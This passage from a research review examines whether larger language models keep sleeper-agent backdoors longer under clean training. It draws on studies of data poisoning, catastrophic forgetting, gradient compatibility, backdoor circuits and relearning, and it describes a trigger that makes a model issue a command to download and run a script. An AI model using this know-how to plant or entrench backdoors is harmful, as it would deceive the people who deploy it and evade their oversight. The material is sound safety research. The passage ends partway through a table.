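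They tested whether the size trend depends on the poisoning rate and found no sign that it does for the code backdoor. But the lowest rate they tested was 0.5%, and an attacker poisoning web-scale training data would probably control a far smaller share of it.

For the 2025 version, Bowen and colleagues also trained four OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. Only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, to a moderate degree, at the 2% rate. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, but if GPT-4o mini is smaller than GPT-4o, as its name suggests, this result goes against the trend.

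### From "will" to "may"

Both versions of the paper describe the evidence that larger models learn sleeper-agent behaviour faster as "inconclusive but suggestive". Elsewhere in the 2024 version, Bowen and colleagues were less cautious. In the discussion, they raised the possibility that such behaviour "will become easier to insert via data poisoning but more difficult to remove" as models grow, and in the conclusion they repeated that it would become easier to implant. In an appendix caption, they described the trends as highly statistically significant, but the regression did not support this for the code backdoor.

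The 2025 version changed "will" to "may" and dropped the prediction about sleeper agents from its conclusion. The regression results behind that prediction are identical in both versions, and the revised wording fits them better.

Bowen and colleagues based their claim about insertion on their own experiments, but took their claim about removal from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 result. Bowen and colleagues never tried to remove the backdoors they had inserted, so their work adds no evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. In the introduction to their 2025 paper, they also say that sleeper-agent behaviour may be harder to detect in larger models, but they did not test this either.

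Combining the two claims also risks counting one effect twice. If Hubinger's largest models kept their backdoors because they had learned them more strongly, the backdoors would be harder to remove because they were easier to insert. The danger to someone deploying the model would remain. But an attacker could then make a small model's backdoor just as persistent by training the model for longer, and the 2024 result would be little evidence about resistance to removal.

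### Matching models on initial strength

Bowen and colleagues gave every model about 6,250 updates, which is a fair way to compare how fast models learn. In a removal experiment, however, the same schedule could give larger models stronger backdoors before removal begins. To tell whether a backdoor resists removal or was just learned more strongly, the experiment would need to match models on initial backdoor strength instead of the number of insertion steps.

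Researchers could instead save each model at many points while training in the backdoor, and measure the probability of the backdoor response on triggered prompts. They would choose one saved copy of each size so that this probability is about the same across sizes, then give all the copies the same removal training. Choosing copies that all have a 100% attack success rate would not be enough, as the example at the start of this section shows.

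The matched small model would probably have gone through more insertion steps. This could bias the comparison by making its backdoor harder to remove, because longer insertion generally made the backdoors in the 70B Llama models more persistent, and the extra steps might entrench a backdoor in ways its initial strength doesn't capture. The researchers could train a second set of models for the same number of steps and match their backdoors' strength by varying the number of poisoned examples. They should also measure strength in several prompt formats, since a larger model's backdoor may work in more of them.

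Testing several initial strengths at each size would be better still. Zhan and colleagues varied strength within a single model and found that it had a large effect on survival. One could plot the backdoor's survival against its initial strength for each size. If the points for all sizes fell on one curve, differences in initial strength would be enough to explain why larger models keep their backdoors. If larger models still kept more of the backdoor at the same initial strength, that would be evidence that their backdoors are harder to remove.

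## Whether larger models forget less

Even if two models start with equally strong backdoors, clean training might weaken the larger model's backdoor less. Weakening a backdoor this way is a form of forgetting, so if larger models forget less in general, they should also keep backdoors longer. But researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure forgetting, and some comes from whether they test what the model learned in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

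### Two early studies with opposite answers

In *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022), Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found that larger pretrained models forgot less when they learned new tasks. More pretraining data also reduced forgetting. They linked the effect of scale to the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes from each input. In larger pretrained models, the representations of different classes were closer to orthogonal, so they overlapped less.

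A single layer of a network shows why this could matter. Suppose the layer multiplies a representation by a matrix of weights. A training step on a clean input with representation h₁ changes the weights, and this changes the layer's output for another input, with representation h₂, by

−η g (h₁ · h₂),

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the two representations are orthogonal, their product is zero and the step leaves the second output alone. (In a real network, the step also changes earlier layers, and so changes h₂ itself.)

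It is less clear that this protects a backdoor. A triggered prompt is usually an ordinary prompt with a marker added, so its representation probably overlaps heavily with those of clean prompts at any model size. The backdoor would be better protected in a larger model if the marker's own contribution to the representation overlapped less with clean prompts, but Ramasesh and colleagues didn't test this because they studied classes rather than triggers.

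A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite trend in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained each of four BLOOMZ models, with 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the average percentage drop in a model's general test results over the five stages. On questions about domain knowledge, forgetting rose with every step in size, from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

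Luo and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the larger models had more knowledge to lose. The four models began with domain knowledge scores between 27% and 33% and ended between 24% and 26%. Random guessing among four answers gives 25%. All four therefore fell to about the level of guessing, but for the smallest model that was a drop of only about 2 points.

The reading comprehension results show how much the conclusion depends on the starting score. These questions also have four answer choices, so a model guessing at random would score about 25%. The last column of the table subtracts those 25 points before calculating how much each model kept.

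| Model | Score before | Score after | Share of score kept | Share kept above guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1B | 36.8% | 27.3% | 74% | 19% |
| 1.7B | 42.7% | 30.1% | 71% | 29% |
| 3B | 48.3% | 31.4% | 65% | 27% |
| 7.1B | 48.8% | 33.1% | 68% | 34% |

On raw scores, the smallest model kept the most and the two largest kept the least, but after subtracting the score expected from guessing, the largest model kept the most and the smallest the least. The second calculation seems fairer, because forgetting can't lower the part of a score that comes from guessing. It removes most of the reason to think larger models forget more, but it doesn't establish that they forget less, because the researchers trained on the tasks in only one order.

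Attack success rates don't have this particular problem, because a model without the backdoor almost never produces the backdoor response.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's rather than with the correct answers. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 2 7B chat. After 200 updates on a set of instructions, the model's accuracy on a reasoning test fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2% of the questions. It had lost some correct answers and gained others, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the accuracy score.

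The paper's scaling law has the form

forgetting = s − c[(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ,

where P is the number of parameters that fine-tuning adjusts, N is the number of updates, and the other letters are positive constants. Forgetting therefore increases with both P and N. It is easy to misread this as a law about model size, but P counts only the added LoRA parameters, which Kalajdzievski varied by changing the LoRA rank from 8 to 256. The model underneath was the same in every run.

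In the same data, the better the model learned the new material, the more it forgot. A straight line relating forgetting to the loss on the new material explained about 95% of the variation in forgetting for one dataset and 97% for the other, almost regardless of LoRA rank. From this, Kalajdzievski infers that larger models forget more mainly because they learn the new task better. That could help explain Luo and colleagues' trend, but the inference extends a pattern found within one model to differences between models. Researchers could test it by comparing how much models of different sizes have forgotten when they have all learned the new task equally well.

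### From 41 million to 1.3 billion parameters

The clearest evidence that larger models forget less comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on text from 12 sources, including scientific papers, emails and mathematics problems. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of fine-tuning text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and sometimes mixed in a little pretraining text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, at the point in each run where the model best predicted unseen text from the fine-tuning source.

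The results fit the equation

loss after = loss before + A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where N is now the number of parameters in the whole model, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted for each source. More fine-tuning text means more forgetting, and more parameters mean less. The exponent α ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, so a model ten times larger has between 2 and 6.5 times less of the forgetting that depends on size. With 30 million tokens of scientific papers and no pretraining text, the constants imply that the loss rises by about 0.68 in the smallest model and 0.11 in the largest.

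Bethune and colleagues also report that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. The figure comes from a chart of the effects of forgetting, which seems to measure progress in training compute. Loss falls quickly early in pretraining and slowly later, so a small rise can undo the progress made with most of that compute. The figure can't mean 80% of the improvement in loss. A model that guesses at random among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of 10.4, and pretraining removes most of that, so a rise of less than 1 undoes only a small part of the improvement. The chart's caption also refers to runs with 1% pretraining text in the mixture, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main advice that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting.

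The trend is consistent across sources, but the larger models differed in more than size. The researchers used about 100 tokens of pretraining text per parameter, so the largest model saw roughly 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also fine-tuned the two largest models at less than a third of the learning rate they used for the other three. The learning rate is probably not the main cause of the trend, because a law fitted only to the three smaller models predicted the larger models' loss with an average error of 0.83%. However, a small error is easier to achieve here because most of the predicted loss was already present before fine-tuning.

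The researchers hypothesize that small models have to divide their capacity between old and new material, while larger ones can learn a new task and keep most of what they learned before.

### Larger models show no consistent trend

The advantage does not clearly continue in larger models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used SFT to train Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions. They measured forgetting with six general tests of abilities such as common sense, following instructions and writing code.

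To keep one learning rate from favouring some sizes, the researchers tried many combinations of settings. For each size, they then found the best general ability a model could keep at each level of accuracy on the chemistry questions. The larger models began with better general ability, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes. To become very accurate on the chemistry questions, every model had to lose a substantial part of its general ability.

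Shenfeld and colleagues present this as a test of earlier claims that larger models forget less. They list Luo and colleagues as supporting these claims, but that study reported that larger models forget more.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict Bethune and colleagues' law. If forgetting falls as a power of model size, most of the fall happens among very small models, and going from 3 to 14 billion parameters might make too little difference to detect. The two studies also measure different things. A model can become slightly worse at predicting general text without failing more test questions, and it can fail more questions just because fine-tuning has changed how it answers.

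In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of model sizes and abilities. They trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical material. They used 28 existing benchmarks to measure changes in knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour and the ability to follow a required format. Forgetting differed a great deal between families but did not consistently depend on size. After SFT on legal material, for example, the length and detail of answers fell by 39% in Gemma models and 36% in Llama models, but by only 3% in Qwen models.

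The exceptions described in the main results favour the larger models. Small and medium models lost the most mathematical ability and the most willingness to attempt tasks with missing information. Smaller models also lost more of their ability to cite the right source. But Thede and colleagues tested only two models above 14 billion parameters, and one of them, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion parameters active at a time. It is among the smallest models in the study by active parameters. They also trained all seven models with the same configuration, which may have been harsher at some sizes.

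### Forgetting under SFT and RL

The type of later training affects forgetting more reliably than model size does. In *CapTrack*, SFT caused the most forgetting and DPO caused much less. Because the two methods used different data, Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison under matched conditions, and average performance fell by 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO. In medium-sized models, a form of RL caused about as much forgetting on average as DPO.

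Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with RL in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same prompts for both. As the model improved at mathematics, science questions or tool use, RL left its other abilities almost unchanged, while SFT damaged them. The best predictor of this damage was KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Measured only on prompts from the new task, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor.

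On this account, RL causes less forgetting because the model learns from responses it already produces. A task usually has many correct answers. RL makes the model's own correct answers more probable, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, whereas SFT pushes the model towards whatever answers the examples contain. The researchers tested this in the image experiment by calculating the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The difference in forgetting therefore comes from how far training moves the model, and SFT can cause little forgetting if its examples resemble what the model would have written anyway.

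This fits some of the backdoor results. For example, RL had little effect on Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, and pirate-style answers worked better than ordinary ones against the Llama backdoors. But staying close to the original model is not enough to protect a backdoor if the training data works against the behaviour itself, as in Sanderson and colleagues' harmlessness RL.

It also suggests measuring how far RL moved each model's output probabilities on the safety prompts, which would show whether RL simply changed Anthropic's larger models less in the 2024 comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues can't settle this question because they varied model size only for SFT.

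### Elasticity and its two predictions

Most of these studies measure how well a model keeps abilities acquired in pretraining. A backdoor inserted by fine-tuning is a later and much smaller addition. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models lose what they learned in fine-tuning much more easily than what they learned in pretraining. The paper calls this "elasticity", a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour under further training. Elasticity consists of resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to that behaviour faster the further fine-tuning has moved it away.

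Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. They derive that when a model trained on a large pretraining dataset and a small fine-tuning dataset is then trained on a little new data, its compression of each old dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 100 billion tokens and fine-tuning used 100 million, fine-tuned behaviour would deteriorate about 1,000 times as fast as pretrained behaviour. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force. They name the theory's main limitation as its assumption about how probability is distributed over possible texts.

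The researchers first trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models given more of the first training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster during the second. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. More pretraining data had the same effect.

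If elasticity really does increase with size, it leads to two opposite predictions about backdoors. Ji and colleagues did not test either one, and both are inferences from their account:

- A larger model should lose a backdoor inserted by fine-tuning sooner. Before the insertion, the model would have answered a prompt containing the marker normally, and clean training should pull it back towards that behaviour.
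- A larger model should keep a backdoor planted in pretraining longer, because the backdoor is then part of the behaviour to which the model returns.

The first prediction contradicts the 2024 result, since Anthropic inserted its backdoors after pretraining. It matches the direction of the Llama comparisons and of some of Cui and colleagues' results, though both are confounded. The second prediction would fit the rise in Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, but that rise may be due more to learning than to retention.

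The second prediction is also less well supported than it seems. In the mathematical theory, the size of a dataset matters, but not when the model learned it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents contained about 100 million tokens. If they count as part of the pretraining data, the backdoor should be very durable. If they count as a separate dataset, it should be as fragile as one inserted with 100 million tokens of fine-tuning data. The informal idea that models return to pretrained behaviour supports the prediction, but the equations don't determine how to count the poisoned documents.

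The size trend also has a simpler possible explanation. The second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the larger models may have lost the first behaviour faster simply because they learn new behaviour faster. The experiments on resistance don't clearly support a size effect either. Ji and colleagues compared how easily a model could move back towards an earlier stage of fine-tuning with how easily it could move forward towards a later one. Moving back was always easier, but the difference was greater for Llama 2 7B in five of nine comparisons and for Llama 2 13B in the other four.

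Some later evidence suggests that harmless training can pull models back towards pretrained behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model on different selections of ordinary instructions. Training on the examples that called for the largest weight changes left both models closer to their pretrained versions, and further from their safety-trained ones, than training on examples that called for moderate changes. This makes elasticity more relevant to clean training, but the two models can't show a trend with size because they are too similar in size and come from different families.

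### Broad abilities and one hidden response

Even a firm answer about general forgetting might not apply to backdoors. General tests measure abilities that ordinary inputs use, whereas clean training does not exercise a backdoor. Training a model to write legal summaries, for example, still exercises its grammar, vocabulary and much of its knowledge, which may help to preserve them. In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, adding even 1% of pretraining text greatly reduced forgetting, presumably because it exercised abilities the model would otherwise have lost.

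That could make a backdoor either more fragile or sturdier than a broad ability. It could be sturdier if the model detects the marker through weights that clean prompts hardly use, because clean training may not change those weights much. The outcome depends on how the model stores the backdoor, which average scores on general tests give almost no information about.

Averages can hide large changes. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in *CapTrack* improved by 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its performance on tasks in other languages fell by 16.4%. A backdoor is far narrower than the ability to work in other languages, so it could disappear or survive without visibly changing the general scores.

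Refusals of harmful requests are a closer comparison to backdoors, since a particular kind of input triggers them and ordinary training data may contain few examples of it. Kalajdzievski found that Llama 2 7B chat refused 32 of 50 harmful instructions before fine-tuning, 24 after training on news articles and 16 after training on general instructions. Narrow behaviours other than backdoors can therefore fade without training meant to remove them. Thede and colleagues measured refusals across their seven models and found that DPO weakened them in the Qwen and Llama families, with no clear dependence on size. But harmful requests resemble one another and ordinary requests much more than an arbitrary marker does, and safety training reinforces refusal with many examples.

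A direct test would put models of several sizes through the same clean training and track both the backdoor's strength and the loss of general ability. If the models that lost less general ability also kept more of the backdoor, studies of general forgetting would become much better evidence about backdoors.

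## Three explanations and what they predict

If larger models do keep some backdoors longer, there are three possible reasons that concern how a large model stores or protects what it has learned. A fourth possible reason, which does not depend on protection, is that the large model learned the backdoor better.

The spare-capacity explanation is that a model has limited room for separate behaviours. When a small model learns something new in clean training, it has to reuse weights that support the backdoor, whereas a large model has room for both. Hubinger's account of deceptive reasoning is a version of this idea. If the spare-capacity explanation is right, anything that uses up the spare room should make a backdoor easier to remove, even in a large model.

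The weaker-forgetting explanation is that later updates disturb earlier learning less in a large model than in a small one, and that this includes the backdoor. Spare capacity need not be the reason. For example, a large model may already predict the clean data well, so training on it changes little. If weaker forgetting is the right explanation, the amount of general ability a model loses should roughly indicate how much of its backdoor it has lost. Hu and colleagues' hypothesis about rare associations is a narrower claim of the same kind.

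One explanation is more robust conditional computation. A backdoored model has to compute something different when the trigger is present, and a larger model may separate triggered from ordinary inputs so well that training on ordinary inputs barely affects its response to triggered ones. This would protect only behaviour that depends on a precise condition, so a model could forget how to write legal summaries while its backdoor stayed intact.

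These three explanations can all be true, since spare capacity may let a model build separate mechanisms for triggered inputs. Stronger insertion is an alternative to all three, because a backdoor that starts out stronger can last longer even if nothing protects it.

How a backdoor is inserted can greatly affect how hard it is to remove. *TARE* (2026), a paper on the costs of removing backdoors from image classifiers, applied the same fine-tuning procedure to two sets of backdoored models. Afterward, the average attack success rate was 1.5% in the models from BackdoorBench and 36.9% in the paper's own models. The paper attributes such gaps to how intensely the models trained on the poisoned data, and treats this as an established result.

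### What one clean step does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues use a short calculation to separate the strength of a backdoor from the effect of clean training on it. Let L be the backdoor loss, the negative log probability of the backdoor response to a triggered prompt. Its gradient, G_bd, is the direction of weight change that raises L fastest. G_cl is the gradient of the loss on clean data.

A clean training step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηG_cl. For a small step, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately the inner product of its gradient with this movement, so

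L(θ − ηG_cl) ≈ L(θ) − η G_bd · G_cl.

This is a first-order approximation, which ignores how the gradients change during the step. If the inner product is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step has no first-order effect on the backdoor.

In a hypothetical example, a model starts with a backdoor loss of 0.05, so the probability of the backdoor response is e^(−0.05), or about 0.95. The step size is 0.0001 and the inner product is −2, so each clean step adds 0.0002 to the loss. If the inner product stays the same, 3,000 steps add 0.6. This raises the loss to 0.65 and lowers the probability to e^(−0.65), or about 0.52.

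Halving the inner product to −1 would leave the probability at 0.70. With the original inner product but a starting loss of 0.5, the probability would start at 0.61 and end at 0.33. A backdoor can therefore survive clean training better either because the training weakens it less or because it starts out stronger.

Spare capacity, weaker forgetting and robust conditional computation would all bring the inner product closer to zero. Spare capacity and robust conditional computation would keep the backdoor separate, making the gradients more nearly perpendicular. With weaker forgetting, the model would already predict the clean data well, so the clean gradient would be shorter. Stronger insertion would instead affect the starting loss. Measuring the inner product and the starting loss could therefore distinguish stronger insertion from the other explanations, but a small inner product wouldn't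 show which of the others was responsible.

### Where the constant-gradient assumption fails

The inner product wouldn't actually stay at −2 for 3,000 steps, partly because the backdoor gradient is very small when the response's probability is close to 1 and grows as that probability falls.

If p is the probability of the backdoor response and m = log(p/(1 − p)) is its log odds, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of m. The factor 1 − p is about 0.05 at p = 0.95 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. So if the gradient of m stays the same, the backdoor gradient becomes about ten times longer as p falls from 0.95 to 0.5.

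A more realistic assumption may be that each clean step lowers the log odds by the same amount. In the example, the log odds start at 3.0 and initially fall by about 0.0041 per step. At that rate, they would fall by 12.3 over 3,000 steps, to −9.3, and the probability would end below 0.01% instead of at 52%.

The two assumptions also differ in how much initial strength matters. Suppose the log odds start at 15, which makes the response practically certain. With a constant inner product of −2, the final probability is 0.55, barely above the 0.52 in the original example. If the log odds fall steadily instead, they end at 2.7, which is a probability of 0.94.

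The second calculation fits Zhan and colleagues' measure of strength, because the negative logarithm of the loss almost equals the log odds when the response is nearly certain. A difference of one or two points on this measure can then determine whether a backdoor survives.

The log odds won't fall at a constant rate either. Both gradients change direction as the weights move, and the clean gradient usually shrinks as the model learns the clean data. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so the step isn't −ηG_cl. A constant negative inner product can only raise the backdoor loss, so it can't make the backdoor return, as it did in the Llama models. Zhan and colleagues note that the approximation is local and doesn't predict the full course of SFT or the effects of RL.

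### Varying strength and compatibility

To test the calculation, Zhan and colleagues compared variants of one backdoored coding agent. They measured how far clean training supports or opposes a backdoor by its gradient compatibility,

C = G_bd · G_cl / ‖G_bd‖,

where ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. This is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient. Dividing by the length removes the effect of the backdoor gradient being short when the response is almost certain.

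In one comparison, the researchers varied strength while keeping compatibility between −0.009 and 0.008. The attack success rate after clean SFT rose from 23% in the weakest variants to as much as 95% in the strongest. They then varied compatibility in two groups of models, one with strengths of 12.8 to 13.0 and the other with strengths of 14.5 to 14.8. In both groups, the success rate generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. Each variant went through clean SFT at least twice.

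The strength comparison is good evidence that, when model size, trigger and clean data are the same, a backdoor's strength helps predict whether it survives. An effect this large would be hard to explain if the inner product were constant, but a steady fall in the log odds would easily produce it.

These comparisons don't prove that strength alone caused the difference. Changing the weights to strengthen a backdoor can also change other properties, such as how widely the backdoor is spread through the model. Keeping initial compatibility within a narrow range doesn't hold those properties fixed, and compatibility itself can change once clean training begins. It probably did change in the weakest variants, since a compatibility near zero predicts almost no erosion at first. Zhan and colleagues accept that their comparisons separate strength from compatibility only approximately, and they leave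 open how much each contributes by itself.

The original backdoors in the size comparison also lay outside the ranges the researchers had held fixed:

| Model | Initial strength | Compatibility | Attack success rate after clean SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B total, about 3B active | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

Neither strength nor compatibility rises steadily with size. The 7B model has the highest strength, compatibility and final rate. The two-factor account predicts this, although three models are too few to establish the pattern.

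The difference in initial strength might be enough to explain the 7B model's advantage over the 3B model. Treated as probabilities, the final success rates of 8% and 20% correspond to log odds of −2.4 and −1.4, a gap of about 1.1. The initial strengths differ by 1.4, so if clean SFT had lowered the log odds equally in both models, that difference would have more than accounted for the final gap. This is only a rough check, because the attack success rate measures how often the agent issues the complete command, not the command's average probability.

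Matching models of different sizes on compatibility would be harder than matching them on initial strength, because the length of the clean gradient depends on the number of weights and on how well the model already predicts the data. The researchers also calculated these three values with clean tasks that they didn't use in the later SFT.

Two other variants of the 7B agent bear on conditional computation. They showed the backdoor on 99% and 87% of ordinary prompts, so they barely distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones. Clean SFT reduced both rates to 0% within its first pass through the data, although the variants' strengths, 9.3 and 11.7, were close to the original's 10.9. This makes sense because every clean example could directly correct the unwanted behaviour.

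Both variants also had negative compatibility, which could have weakened the backdoor. But one had a compatibility of −0.058, slightly less negative than the original model's −0.079, and still lost its backdoor completely. Its lower initial strength may explain part of the difference, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of firing on ordinary prompts. The result suggests that separating triggered from ordinary inputs helps a backdoor survive, but it doesn't show that larger models separate them better.

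### Backdoor circuits in three models

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, the source of the marker example, looks for the parts of a model that carry out the backdoor. The researchers inserted the backdoor into Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B using a modified form of LoRA that divides the added weights into units. Each unit detects one pattern in its input and adds another to the output. Only about an eighth of the units can be active for each token.

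In these experiments, a circuit is a set of units that passes two tests. Switching off the set must stop the backdoor on all 1,000 triggered test prompts. Switching off all the other added units must leave the backdoor working about as well as before.

When the added units covered nine layers, the median circuit contained 7.4% of them in Gemma and 22.7% in the 1.5B Qwen model. Switching off these circuits preserved almost all of the improvement in instruction-following from fine-tuning, so the backdoor and the ordinary behaviour depended largely on different units.

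With ordinary LoRA, the corresponding circuits contained 69.4% and 90.7% of the units. Switching off a random set of the same size usually also stopped the backdoor. So the separation comes partly from the modified training method, and backdoors inserted in the usual way may be much more mixed up with other behaviour.

The clearest difference between model sizes appeared when the researchers added units to only one layer. Switching off the circuit left a median of 12% of the instruction-following improvement in Gemma and 9% in the 1.5B Qwen model. But all five 7B models kept their instruction-following, and their circuits were considerably smaller.

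The 7B models had 700 added units, compared with 448 in Gemma and 294 in the smaller Qwen, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference. In an earlier version of the test, increasing the single-layer Gemma model from 448 to 1,792 units didn't help, and the median share of the improvement that survived fell from 54% to 45%. Something about the larger base model may therefore have made separation easier. The comparison is weak because fine-tuning had improved the 7B model less, which makes its score less precise, and because there was no ordinary-LoRA run at that size.

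A further experiment tested the effect of room while keeping the base model the same. The researchers trained nine-layer versions of Gemma with different numbers of units, three times each:

| Added units | Runs with a circuit that passed both tests | Median improvement kept after removing the circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 504 | 0 of 3 | Not applicable |
| 1,008 | 1 of 3 | 60% |
| 2,016 | 2 of 3 | 94% |
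| 4,032 | 3 of 3 | 100% |

More room made the backdoor easier to separate from ordinary behaviour, which supports one part of the spare-capacity explanation, although adding still more units made little difference. The researchers didn't test the other part, that a separated backdoor lasts longer, because they put none of these models through clean training.

They also found that several different circuits could pass both tests in the same model. In single-layer Gemma, searching in a different order produced circuits that shared only 7% to 23% of their units. Having several circuits might help a backdoor survive damage to one of them. But the circuits can't be fully independent, because switching off 1.2% to 6.8% of the units stopped the backdoor in every group of models the researchers trained with their modified method.

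### Exact triggers and shared machinery

If larger models compute the trigger condition more precisely, they should respond less often to prompts that almost match the trigger. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) compares four Qwen2.5 models. Fu and Gao used LoRA to insert a backdoor that makes the model give a command to download and run a script when the prompt ends with a code comment. They then tested the models with 20 different prompt endings.

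The 0.5B model gave the command on 60.4% of these prompts, compared with 5.4% for the 3B model and 12.9% for the 7B model. All three always responded to the trigger used in training. Apart from the rise between 3B and 7B, the rates on these prompts fit the fall in false activations that Hoeksema saw in the same model family.

Numerical precision complicates the comparison. Fu and Gao stored each weight in 16 bits for the 0.5B model and in 4 bits for the 3B and 7B models. They tested the 1.5B model both ways, and its rate was 6.7% at 16 bits and 34.2% at 4 bits. If lower precision raises the rate at other sizes too, the 3B and 7B models might have responded less often at 16 bits, which would make the difference between sizes larger. But the 16-bit 1.5B model also gave the command on only half of the prompts with the real trigger, so its backdoor may just have been weaker.

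The TopKLoRA models don't show a similar trend. In a test of 15 versions of each Qwen model on 1,000 prompts with a harmless tag in place of the trigger, the 1.5B and 7B models each produced the hostile line 4 times in 15,000 attempts. Every version had trained on 10,000 prompts that paired the harmless tag with a normal answer. With enough counterexamples, a small model can apparently learn a simple condition as precisely as a larger one.

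Even a very precise backdoor may rely on some of the same mechanisms as other backdoors. When Bouger and colleagues trained a model to ignore one known trigger, the training also suppressed backdoors with other triggers. This effect grew quickly as the share of training passages containing the known trigger increased, then levelled off.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses this kind of sharing to remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The method inserts a second, known backdoor for the same task, then removes the known one. This greatly reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate at both model sizes tested. The method failed when the two backdoors had different tasks, where one made the model write negative opinions and the other made it comply with harmful requests. The paper suggests that such backdoors may share few mechanisms.

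These results are consistent with robust conditional computation, because ordinary clean training includes no triggers. But they show that the protection can be narrower than it seems, since a model that responds only to its exact trigger may still lose that response when trained to ignore a different one.

### Relearning a suppressed backdoor

A low attack success rate could mask a difference between model sizes if larger models keep more of a suppressed backdoor in their weights. Fu and Gao tested for remnants of a backdoor by suppressing it and then measuring how quickly the model relearned it.

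They suppressed the backdoors by editing the LoRA weights. For each part of the LoRA, they found the main direction in which a trigger-like ending changed its output, and removed that direction. This reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all four Qwen models. They then trained some of the models on five triggered examples.

After one pass through these examples, the 0.5B model with the suppressed backdoor showed it on all 12 test prompts, while a copy that had never had the backdoor showed it on none. The first-pass loss was 0.399 for the suppressed model and 2.270 for the copy. By the end of the second pass, both models showed the backdoor every time, so testing only then would have missed the difference.

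The backdoor also returned fully after one pass in the 1.5B and 3B models:

| Model | First-pass loss after suppression | First-pass loss with no earlier backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 0.399 | 2.270 |
| 1.5B | 0.017 | 2.461 |
| 3B | 0.076 | Not reported |

The lower losses of the two larger models suggest that they kept more of the backdoor. Faster learning in general doesn't seem to explain the gap between 0.5B and 1.5B, because among models that never had the backdoor, the 1.5B model learned the examples no faster than the 0.5B model. But the loss rises again at 3B, and the same editing method may have removed a different share of the backdoor from each model. The results also come from models whose weights were edited, and clean training may leave something different behind.

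In the 0.5B model, Fu and Gao removed increasing amounts of the trigger's effect on the LoRA's output. After one pass, the backdoor returned on every test prompt when 58% of the effect remained, but on none when 12% remained. Scrambling the directions of the backdoored LoRA's changes while keeping their overall size also removed the head start. The head start therefore depended on how much of the trigger-specific signal remained, not on how far the weights were from the original model's.

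The direction of clean training also mattered. Fu and Gao fine-tuned a 0.5B model that had never had the backdoor on 1,000 clean examples, then trained it on the five triggered ones. Its first-pass loss was 3.020, compared with 2.270 without the clean training. When they randomly rotated the changes from clean training but kept their size the same, the loss fell to 2.309. This fits the first-order account, in which a clean update matters only as far as it points along or against the backdoor gradient.

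### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts if researchers change the experiment. The starting point is an ordinary comparison in which a larger model kept a backdoor better than a smaller one.

| Change to the experiment | Spare capacity | Weaker forgetting | Robust conditional computation | Stronger insertion | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
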